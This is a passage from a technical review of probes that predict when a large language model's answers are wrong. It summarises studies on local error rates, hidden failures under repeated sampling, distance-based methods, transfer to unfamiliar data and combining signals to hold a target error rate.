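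Trying several settings on held-out questions can help choose both the weight of the prior and the size of the neighbourhood. A Beta(10, 90) prior has the same average but gives estimates of 0.20 and 0.11. A larger neighbourhood supplies more graded answers but starts to mix questions about cities of culture with questions about capitals.

A high local error rate adds no new information if the probe already gives high scores to that kind of question, so it is more useful to compare the neighbours' average score with their error rate. If the 50 neighbours have an average *p* of 0.35, the probe has already allowed for the problem. If their average is 0.12, the probe underestimates errors on this kind of question, and a low score on a new one deserves less trust. The neighbours should be questions that the probe was not trained on, since its scores on training questions tend to match the grades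 too closely.

In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested local error rates on GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions, whose hidden states are not available to outsiders. They used a separate model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and found the 20 most similar questions in a graded reference set. They then gave a small classifier the 20 grades, the 20 similarities, the average and spread of each, and one or more existing confidence scores.

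The clearest test of the neighbours added them to a single score, the model's own judgement of its answer. The table gives the AUROC without and with the neighbours.

| Questions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.743 → 0.747 | 0.697 → 0.711 | 0.626 → 0.638 |
| Real search queries | 0.715 → 0.735 | 0.703 → 0.721 | 0.734 → 0.753 |
| Science exams | 0.895 → 0.894 | 0.837 → 0.858 | 0.769 → 0.778 |
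| Short factual questions | 0.632 → 0.667 | 0.640 → 0.649 | 0.644 → 0.662 |

Using the neighbours helped in 11 of 12 cases, but the average gain was only about 0.015. It also improved calibration, most clearly for GPT-4.1 on real search queries, where the expected calibration error fell from 0.322 to 0.025, but rescaling the model's verdict with one fitted number gave better calibration in 7 of the 12 cases. When Mbacke and colleagues also gave the classifier measures based on 20 extra answers per question, it beat the best existing method in 11 cases, by up to 0.074. Some of that gain comes from combining several confidence scores rather than from the neighbours.

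Text similarity groups questions by topic and wording. Hidden states might group them by how the model processes them, which could work better, but this experiment couldn't test that. The experiment also gave every answer to a question the same neighbours, so they couldn't help distinguish the answer "York" from the answer "Glasgow".

### Failures that a few trials do not show

Because a model's answers are partly random, it can pass several trials on a prompt and fail a later one. If the chance of failure is 2% on each trial, the model has a 90% chance of passing five trials in a row and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150.

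Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used similar prompts to predict where such hidden failures would appear. They studied unsafe responses rather than wrong answers. Their main test ran two small open models on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. They sampled five responses to each prompt, and later a separate 150.

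A classifier made of many small decision trees ranked the prompts that had passed all five trials. It used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning and 35 features of its text, such as length and readability. It was trained only on results from the five trials and always tested on prompts with intents it had not seen. The ranking was evaluated by how many hidden failures were in the top 10%.

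| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe share of responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed 5 trials but failed later | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |
| Of these, found in the top 10% | 201 (25.4%) | 40 (18.7%) |
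| Of these, missed | 589 (74.6%) | 174 (81.3%) |

Five trials were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they missed about half of Qwen's failure-prone prompts and most of Gemma's. The ranking found these hidden failures at 2.5 times the rate of random selection for Qwen and 1.9 times for Gemma. It still missed about 75% of them for Qwen and 81% for Gemma, so a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe.

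Ranking prompts by how many of their 20 nearest neighbours had failed did nearly as well as the classifier. It would have found 23.2% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.2% for Gemma. Picking the longest prompts would have found 16.4% for Gemma, so similarity in meaning may add little for that model.

Grading errors probably affect these numbers. GPT-4o mini graded the responses, and when Broadwater and Broadwater checked 200 of its grades by hand, 19% of the responses it had marked as failures were acceptable. A single mistaken failure mark in 150 responses is enough to count as a hidden failure. No one has run the same experiment on factual errors, which may cluster differently.

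### Grouping errors that share a feature

A local error rate doesn't explain why the model fails. Slice discovery looks for groups of errors that share a feature people can recognise. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. The model may associate cold cities with the north, and if so, other questions about cold cities may form a failure region.

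Sorting thousands of errors by hand is slow, so active slice discovery chooses which examples to show to a person. A classifier first trains on a few examples that people have marked as inside or outside a slice. A person then labels the examples whose classifications are least certain, and the classifier trains again on the larger set.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using hidden states from the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In their best result, a small neural network identified comments in the "disagree" slice with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A linear classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%. The linear classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when they replaced the hidden states with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features. Learning to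 recognize slices based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder to recognize, probably because their comments share fewer words.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, partly because the 85.8% is the highest test accuracy reached during training, which chance can inflate. If 80% of comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "outside" would score 80%. More importantly, people had defined the slices in advance, and the test measured whether the classifier could recognise a slice, not whether the model made more errors inside it. The experiment suggests that mapping a slice takes few labels once someone suspects it exists, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

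*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for unknown failures by having a language model with web search and a code interpreter write new questions with checkable answers. The paper uses "probing" to mean questioning a model, not reading its hidden states. The search alternates between new topics and variations on earlier questions, and spends more effort where the tested model has been failing.

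GPT-5.2 described what was wrong with each answer. The failures were then clustered by question and description together, because clustering by question alone would group different mistakes on the same topic. For each cluster, a language model compared typical failures with similar questions that the tested model got right, and described what the failures had in common.

For four models that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, the search produced 10 to 19 clusters of failures, compared with 2 to 6 from existing benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmark failures formed two clusters averaging 114 cases, while the search found 11 clusters averaging 14. Smaller clusters are easier to interpret, but the clustering left out 32% to 51% of failures in the five models with reported figures.

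A reliability probe can't use these clusters directly, because placing an answer in a cluster requires a description of its error, and describing the error requires knowing the right answer. A working system would need another classifier to recognise the risky kinds of question before anyone had graded the answer. The model's error rate on the generated questions, which reached 90% for Llama-3.1-8B on programming, also doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use, because the search is designed to find questions that the model gets wrong.

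### Distance from the training data

When a question resembles no graded example, a system can at least measure how unusual it is. Density methods do this by modelling where the training data lie. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *D*, whose square is

*D*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

Here μ is the average and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the training data. (In the formula for a Bayesian probe, Σ stood for uncertainty about the weights.) Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. For example, if a hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 0.25, moving 2 units from the average in the first gives *D*² = 4/4 = 1, which is ordinary, while moving 2 units in the second gives *D*² = 4/0.25 = 16, which is very unusual.

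The formula for the distance doesn't use the grades, so reversing every grade in the training set would leave the distance unchanged. The distance therefore measures how unfamiliar a question is, not whether the model gets it wrong. An easy question in an odd format can be far from the training data, while a familiar-looking question that the model answers incorrectly can be close to it. The variance of a Bayesian probe's log-odds has the same limitation.

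*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four tasks and three older open models. The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because wrong answers come from the same model as right ones, so the hidden states for wrong answers need not be unusual.

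Density methods can do much better if they use grades. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, began with the standard approach, which averages the hidden states over an answer and measures one distance. On most of their 11 datasets, it had a PRR close to or below 0, no better than discarding answers at random. They then made four changes:

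- They measured the distance for each token separately and averaged the distances.
- They calculated μ and Σ only from good answers, so that the distance measured how much an answer differed from those. This raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets.
- They subtracted the distance from a set of general background text, which discounts hidden states that are unusual for any purpose.
- They trained a linear regression on the distances from all layers to predict the quality of the answer, and in one version added output confidence.

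The table gives PRR for Llama-3.1-8B on six of the datasets. The "hidden-state classifier" is the neural network introduced by Azaria and Mitchell.

| Questions | Output confidence | Hidden-state classifier | Distances | Distances and output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| School mathematics | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
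| Common misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| Trivia | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| Science exams | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |

The distances alone did worse than output confidence on four of the six datasets. Combining the two made a large difference on general knowledge, but on trivia the combination was only 0.015 better than output confidence alone, and on the last two datasets it was worse. The distances seem to contain some information that output confidence lacks, at least on questions like those in the training data.

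These results don't conflict with those of Agnimo and colleagues. Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted the distribution to good answers and trained a regression on top, which turned the distance into an unusual reliability probe. The plain distance is still useful for finding gaps in a probe's training data, where a system might withhold the probe's score or ask people to grade more examples.

### Where probes are weaker

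Probes seem to read facts less well when a model's answers vary. In *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters for dates and places, such as the year George Washington died. They asked each question about 20 times, sorted the questions by how much the answers varied, and fitted separate probes to overlapping groups of them. The more the answers varied, the worse the probes fitted, with rank correlations between −0.67 and −0.99.

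These probes estimated the date or place itself, so the result applies only indirectly to reliability probes. If a hidden state contains no clear year of death, the model's answers will vary and a probe for the year will fit poorly. A reliability probe only has to detect that the year is missing, which may be easier. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* supports this. It reports significantly higher AUROC for errors in which the model does not strongly associate the subject with the answer it gives.

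In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be right, but it did so less well on the hard problems. After four tokens of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. After 32 tokens, the figures were 0.84 and 0.76.

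The limit of 512 tokens per answer may explain part of the gap, since some answers to hard problems may have been marked wrong only because the model ran out of space. Kirin found a large effect of this kind in another model. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of that model's answers to school mathematics problems were marked correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct.

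Difficulty can also distort comparisons of a probe's performance at different points in the reasoning. In David's data, only 566 of the 1,500 attempts were still going at 512 tokens, and most of those were on hard problems. The probe's overall performance declined as the reasoning got longer, but it stayed about the same within each level of difficulty.

### Hard questions or wrong answers

The main objection to reliability probes is that they may recognise hard questions rather than wrong answers. In David's figures, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.84 on all problems together, higher than on either the easy or the hard ones alone, because the overall figure also reflects the probe's ability to score hard problems above easy ones. A rule that flagged every hard problem would have an AUROC of 0.77 on Qwen3-8B's answers. It would catch 82% of the errors and wrongly flag 27% of the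 right answers, but it would miss every error on an easy problem.

Kirin tested the objection on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. For each question, the model had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens. On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens.

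That comparison did not account for difficulty, so Kirin generated 1,164 more questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline, including its length and the number of reasoning steps required. The next table also shows how often each method scored the right answer better than the wrong one on questions the model had answered both ways.

| Method | AUROC across questions | Right answer preferred, same question |
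|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Probe | 0.683 | 74% |
| All combined | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the probe did no better than the baseline. Combining the two raised AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero. The baseline had an unfair advantage because one of its six facts was which option was correct. Kirin included this fact because the hidden states also contain it, but a deployed system would not have it.

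The probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. Difficulty can't explain this result, because both answers in each pair were to the same question. But the probe may have been detecting how soon the model answered. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came sooner. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, but in only 52% of the others. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases in the same text did as well as the probe on the 73 pairs, at 75%, which means that much of the signal was available without hidden states.

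The result also did not clearly carry over to other settings. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on school mathematics and in 57% on another version of the model, but both intervals include 50%. For trivia, Xi and colleagues' AUROC of 0.650 within questions suggests a real signal, though a much weaker one than the overall figures imply.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measures how much hidden states add to a baseline that already uses the question text, the answer, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. On multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, adding hidden states produced statistically significant gains in AUROC of 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and, when the baseline included the model's full response, 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B.

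On a second task, the models had to name entries in security catalogues, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. Hidden states added only 0.002 to 0.004 to the AUROC. They had little room to improve it, since the identifiers alone gave 0.983 for Qwen, and the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. The multiple-choice result is therefore the better guide, and it suggests a modest gain. But the baseline needed several answers to each question, so a probe may still provide much of the same information with less computation.

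## How probes behave on data unlike their training data

Most results so far come from probes tested on questions like those in their training data. People ask a public chatbot for many kinds of help, so a probe trained on trivia will also have to score medical advice and news summaries. Researchers call such material out-of-distribution data because it differs in kind from the training data.

Studies disagree about how well probes work on data unlike their training data, partly because their tests differ. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier papers and found that no two had used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets.

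### Five distances from the training data

To compare methods on equal terms, Stacey and colleagues built a test called ProbeDrift and trained over 2,000 probes. In the main test, every probe learns from 1,800 graded answers, and only the source of those answers changes. For a probe that will face TriviaQA, the sources are:

- TriviaQA itself
- nine other datasets, a mixture of question sets and summaries, with 200 answers from each
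- one other question set, MedQUAD, on medicine
- three collections of summaries, with 600 from each
- one collection of summaries, of chat conversations

Three of the test sets have short answers, averaging two words, and three have longer ones, averaging about 38. The table gives PRR for Llama-3.1-8B. A PRR of 0 is random and 1 is ideal. The probes are small neural networks that take the average hidden state of the answer's tokens as input.

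| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Output confidence needs no training, so its PRR on short answers is 0.57 in every row. The middle-layer probe beats it only on familiar data. Of the eleven trained methods in the comparison, only one beat output confidence on unfamiliar short answers, by 0.02, and that method already included output confidence. On a second model, Gemma-2-9B, none did. The researchers' remedy therefore relies more on output confidence as answers become less familiar. Output confidence can't serve as a fallback on long answers, where its PRR is −0.01.

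The decline isn't steady. For short answers, training a probe on one dataset from the same task worked less well than training it on summaries. Most of the difference comes from CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, where the probe trained on medical questions had a PRR of 0.03 and the probe trained on three sets of summaries had 0.33. CoQA and summarization both give the model a text to read, which may make CoQA more like summarization than like the medical questions.

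The figures in the table come from single training runs and may make the probes look slightly better than they are. In a reduced version of the test, the middle-layer probe trained on another task had a PRR of 0.30 in the single run, but averaged 0.22 over five runs.

### What changes between datasets

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the hidden states still contain information about correctness, since linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still work. They also conclude that the relation between the hidden states and correctness changes from one dataset to the next. To see what had changed, they compressed the hidden states to the two dimensions that best predicted answer quality in the training data. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality was 0.54 with familiar training data and 0.27 after training on another task. On PubmedQA, a set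 of biomedical questions with long answers, it fell from 0.35 to −0.09.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is high for wrong trivia answers, and the second is high for wrong summaries. A probe trained on trivia learns the weights (1, 0), so it ranks summaries at random, even though the weights (0, 1) would rank them perfectly.

Two papers used cosine similarity to measure the angle between the weights of probes trained on different datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, and that a probe carried over to another dataset only when its weights were aligned with those of the probe trained on that dataset. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares the weights for science exams, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models. No pair had a similarity above 0.31, and most were below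 0.17.

"Orthogonal" is a little strong for these results. A similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016. Even probes at right angles can rank every answer the same way. In the invented example, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would do so if the two numbers always rose and fell together. Tests of transfer are better evidence than angles, and the two mostly agree.

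### Design choices that familiar data hide

Some choices make little difference on data like the training data but a large difference on other data. The next table gives average PRR for six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on two sets of short answers and one of long answers.

| Probe | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
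| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

On another task, the first probe's PRR is more than double that of either alternative. The first column alone gives little reason to prefer that probe, so someone who saw only that column might pick the last token for convenience. Lee and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer makes a modest difference therefore holds for familiar data but not in general. Using four times as much training data helped much less, raising the PRR on another task only from 0.30 to 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

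A probe's results also depend on how answers are graded, especially long answers. The main results use AlignScore, a program that estimates whether an answer is consistent with a reference answer. On PubmedQA, a probe trained on another task had a PRR of 0.19 with AlignScore and 0.46 when Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5's grades for both training and testing. Some of the drop in performance on long answers is therefore due to the grading.

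Taking 0.46 as the true figure would be too generous, though. A probe trained on GPT-5's grades but tested against AlignScore had a PRR of −0.08 even on data like its training data, so the two graders judge long answers by different standards. One of the researchers also judged 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets by hand. Counting ties as half, AlignScore matched the researcher's choice in 92% of pairs of short science answers but only 66% of pairs of news summaries. GPT-5 matched it in 76% of the summary pairs. Until grading improves, nobody can say with much confidence how well probes transfer to long answers.

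### Thousands of numbers or three

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the probe simple and compared 19 kinds of input to it. They used seven question sets with short, yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.

The input that held up best on new answer formats has only three numbers, which they call internal variance. One is the entropy of the output probabilities. Another measures how widely the hidden states of different layers spread. The remaining one measures how much their direction changes:

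circular variance = 1 − length of the average hidden state, after scaling each layer's to length 1

If all the layers point in the same direction, the result is 0. If they cancel out, it is 1.

The table gives AUROC. The first column averages five models and the other two cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Input to the probe | Familiar data | New dataset, same answer format | New answer format |
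|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Share of attention paid to the prompt | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average token probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

Raw hidden states outperform internal variance by about 0.07 on familiar data but trail it by more than 0.10 on a new answer format. A linear probe on three inputs has only four adjustable numbers, so it has little room to learn the quirks of one dataset. Larger neural-network probes improved results from some weak inputs on familiar data but generally did worse when the dataset changed.

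Compressing the input has its own risk, because a linear probe that reads one number can learn only whether high or low values indicate a wrong answer and where to put the threshold. With entropy as the only input, AUROC on new answer formats was 0.421, which is below chance, so the direction learned from some datasets must have been backwards for others. The measure of spread between layers seemed to improve on unfamiliar data, from 0.529 to 0.661, which Srey and colleagues attribute to the same instability. The ranking of inputs also changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B. The evidence therefore supports compact inputs in general more strongly than it supports these three numbers in particular.

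In both studies, probes lose much of their performance on unfamiliar data, and the probe that does best on familiar data may not do best elsewhere. Both studies also support using a language model's grades rather than AlignScore to label short training answers.

Output confidence was the strongest method for Stacey and colleagues but close to useless for Srey and colleagues, probably in large part because they calculated it differently. Stacey and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens, while Srey and colleagues averaged them, and some of their answers had to begin with a fixed phrase, as in "Answer: B". If the model is certain of the first two tokens and gives "B" a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.5 but the average is 0.83, so including the phrase in the average hides most of the model's uncertainty about "B".

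Srey and colleagues found linear probes stable, while Stacey and colleagues found them sometimes fragile, which is another apparent conflict. The fragile probes, fitted in one step with an exact formula, had a PRR of 0.05 on another task. Linear probes trained gradually reached 0.26, about the same as the neural network. Srey and colleagues also trained their probes gradually, stopping once performance on held-out answers no longer improved.

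### From exam questions to open text

In a harder test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 answers from all seven question sets, then used them to score single claims in long texts about people, books, cities, films and other subjects. Grading long texts is expensive, so a ready-made probe would be useful even if only fairly good. The table gives average AUROC over eight groups of texts.

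| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made probe, last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Ready-made probe, internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Average of three ready-made probes | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Entropy of output probabilities, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
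| Semantic entropy | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The ready-made probes on compact inputs mostly outperformed a hidden-state probe trained on a few hundred claims from biographies. They roughly matched semantic entropy, which needs five extra answers. But plain entropy did about as well as any of them without training, so these results give little practical reason to use the probes. An AUROC below 0.70 is also modest. For most of these texts, GPT-5.4 mini judged the claims without reference documents, and its mistakes would lower every figure.

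### When the training questions are too easy

Training a probe requires wrong answers, and good models produce fewer of them every year. If every answer in the training data is right, the best fit makes the constant *b* very negative, which puts every score close to 0. The probe then has no examples of uncertainty in the hidden states to learn from, so it will also give low scores to hard questions.

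Writing harder questions is expensive and helps only temporarily. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) notes that the science benchmark GPQA cost about $120,000 to build. Accuracy on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

Their alternative is to damage a copy of the model until easy questions become difficult for it. They do this either with dropout in the attention layers or with unlearning, which runs training in reverse on the right answers to make them less likely. They train the probe on the damaged copy's hidden states and then use it on the original model, whose answers stay the same. They choose the amount of damage that gives the widest spread of scores on easy questions, so they don't need any hard questions to set it.

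The training set had 1,000 easy questions, on which all three models were over 90% accurate. The table shows how the probes performed on two hard tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, when they read the hidden state after the answer. Each cell gives the Brier score, then AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between *p* and the outcome (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), so lower is better.

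| Test and model | Model's accuracy | Ordinary probe | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.494 / 0.685 | 0.320 / 0.532 | 0.227 / 0.624 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55% | 0.396 / 0.591 | 0.323 / 0.582 | 0.292 / 0.574 |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-12B | 32% | 0.598 / 0.486 | 0.330 / 0.417 | 0.531 / 0.529 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 0.423 / 0.741 | 0.281 / 0.631 | 0.219 / 0.708 |
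| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68% | 0.265 / 0.683 | 0.206 / 0.719 | 0.206 / 0.655 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B | 53% | 0.387 / 0.732 | 0.269 / 0.676 | 0.301 / 0.694 |

Both methods improved the Brier score in every row. The gain came from calibration, because the new probes no longer treated nearly every answer as right. AUROC fell in five of the six rows with dropout, so these probes were usually worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. A trivial probe that always output 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, and dropout beat that in only three of the six rows.

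For a fixed threshold, better calibration can still reduce misses, since wrong answers no longer all score near 0, but it also causes more false alarms on easy questions. On a set of grade-school science questions, dropout made the Brier score worse in five of six cases. For Phi-4, which got 98% of the questions right, dropout raised the Brier score of the probe applied before the answer from 0.026 to 0.119. Unlearning matched or beat the ordinary probe in five of six cases, so it is the safer choice for a service that gets mostly easy questions, though it takes more computation.

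Hager and colleagues also tried training on questions with no knowable answer, such as how a coin had just landed. This made the Brier score worse in all four tests of Phi-4. Examples of aleatoric uncertainty (due to chance) seem to be a poor substitute in training for examples of epistemic uncertainty (due to lack of knowledge).

### Where probes carry over well

The best evidence that probes transfer to a new subject comes from Obeso and colleagues, whose linear probes were trained on long factual texts and trivia but reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on mathematics.

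Stacey and colleagues tested the same researchers' ready-made probes in ProbeDrift and found a PRR of only 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. They scored each whole answer as if it were one name or date, which may not have suited probes built to find invented details. PRR was only 0.37 on TriviaQA, even though the probes' training data included trivia from it.

Probes also work well when a different model wrote the text. Mrykhin and Malykh report that their probes work across models, but that transfer between very different datasets remains difficult. Srey and colleagues had Qwen3-4B read claims written by Qwen3-8B. The average of three ready-made probes had an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.673 when the probes used Qwen3-8B's own hidden states. The result depends on which model reads the claims, however, and the AUROC fell to 0.623 with Gemma-3-12B.

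*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind. An "observer" model reads a passage, a question and a response, and a logistic regression on its hidden states estimates whether the response contains anything the passage doesn't support. The researchers trained the regression on 15,090 human-checked responses from six models, including GPT-4. Its AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observers. Asking the same observers directly gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, though the researchers tried only one wording of the request.

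To imitate a new writer, researchers removed one model's responses from the training data and tested the probe on that model. This lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, but the tasks and the rules for checking responses stayed the same, and all six writers date from 2023. The overall AUROC also somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because the share of responses with unsupported content ranged from 9% to 56% between writers, and a probe raises its score by recognising the weaker ones. When AUROC was calculated separately for each writer, the best observer averaged 0.857.

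Changing the dataset had a larger and less predictable effect. On HaluEval, without further training, AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. The drop on dialogue may be because the training data contained none. But AUROC on summaries also fell, by 0.10 to 0.17, even though the training data included summaries.

A software change can worsen a probe's performance even when the text stays the same. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Companies often lower a model's precision to save memory, so a probe needs retesting after any such change.

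## Combining the signals and deciding when to flag an answer

No published study appears to have added second-order uncertainty, prompt sensitivity and failure regions to one reliability probe and counted how many misses each removes. Researchers have combined signals two at a time, usually a trained score with output confidence or semantic entropy, and have mostly reported AUROC or PRR. To test all three, they would have each method flag the same number of answers from the same set, count the misses, and repeat the count with each signal left out.

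Mishra and colleagues combined hidden states with nine measures of the output and text, which raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772 (the 95% interval for the gain was −0.001 to 0.137). But they predicted which problems are sensitive to an irrelevant detail, not which answers are wrong.

### A second classifier over the scores

The most flexible way to combine signals is to feed them into another small classifier. A logistic regression could take the probe's score, the variance of its log-odds, the share of rewordings that change the answer and the local error rate. It would learn a weight for each signal from graded answers and output a single new *p*.

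*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with two inputs: a probe on the last token of the prompt and a measure of output uncertainty. From each of three question sets (trivia, biomedical research and medical exams), it used 700 questions for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three sets, with semantic entropy from ten sampled answers as the uncertainty measure.

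| Model | Probe | Semantic entropy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.771 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.751 | 0.743 | 0.778 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.693 | 0.802 | 0.738 |

Adding semantic entropy to the probe helped in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 0.03 on average. The two signals overlap only partly, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.54 on trivia. Many of Qwen's trivia answers had a semantic entropy of 0, and among these the probe still often gave wrong answers higher scores than right ones.

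In the paper's detailed results, the combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only 5 of the 12 cases, although the paper also describes it as a consistent improvement on entropy alone. The combination did worse whenever semantic entropy was much better than the probe, which suggests that the second classifier gave the probe too much weight. For example, on Ministral's answers to medical exam questions, the probe scored 0.569, semantic entropy 0.772 and the combination 0.628.

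The training procedure probably explains this. Phillips and colleagues fitted the second classifier to the same 700 answers as the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit 700 answers almost perfectly, so its scores looked far more reliable in training than they were on new questions. The researchers mention this bias but call it mild. Training the second classifier on answers that were not used to train the probe would fix it. Vazhentsev and colleagues did this when they combined distances with output confidence, fitting the distances on one part of the training data and the regression on another.

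Sampling ten answers removes much of a probe's speed advantage. A faster version of the combination replaces semantic entropy with a second probe trained to predict it. This version beat the correctness probe alone in 9 of 12 cases, but by only 0.01 on average.

### Holding to a target error rate

Phillips and colleagues also tested whether selective prediction, which means withholding risky answers, can keep a system's error rate at a chosen level. An operator picks a target, such as 10% errors among the answers that users see. The system finds the most permissive threshold that meets the target on 150 questions set aside for choosing it, then applies that threshold to new questions. If 17% of the answers it shows are wrong, the gap between the actual error rate and the target is 7 percentage points. The researchers averaged this gap over targets from 5% to 30%.

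On trivia, the average gap was 5 points for the combination, 6 for the probe and 8 for semantic entropy. On biomedical questions, it was 16 points for the combination, 22 for the probe and 11 for semantic entropy. All three failed on the medical exam questions, with gaps of 41 points or more. The models got only 17% to 23% of those questions right, so meeting a target of 10% errors would have required withholding almost every answer. When a system withheld every answer, the researchers recorded the model's overall error rate, which makes the system look dangerous when it is useless but harmless.

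Small samples also make strict targets unreliable. If 60 of the 150 questions fall below a threshold, a 5% target allows three errors among them, and one lucky answer can change the threshold.

### Combining ranks
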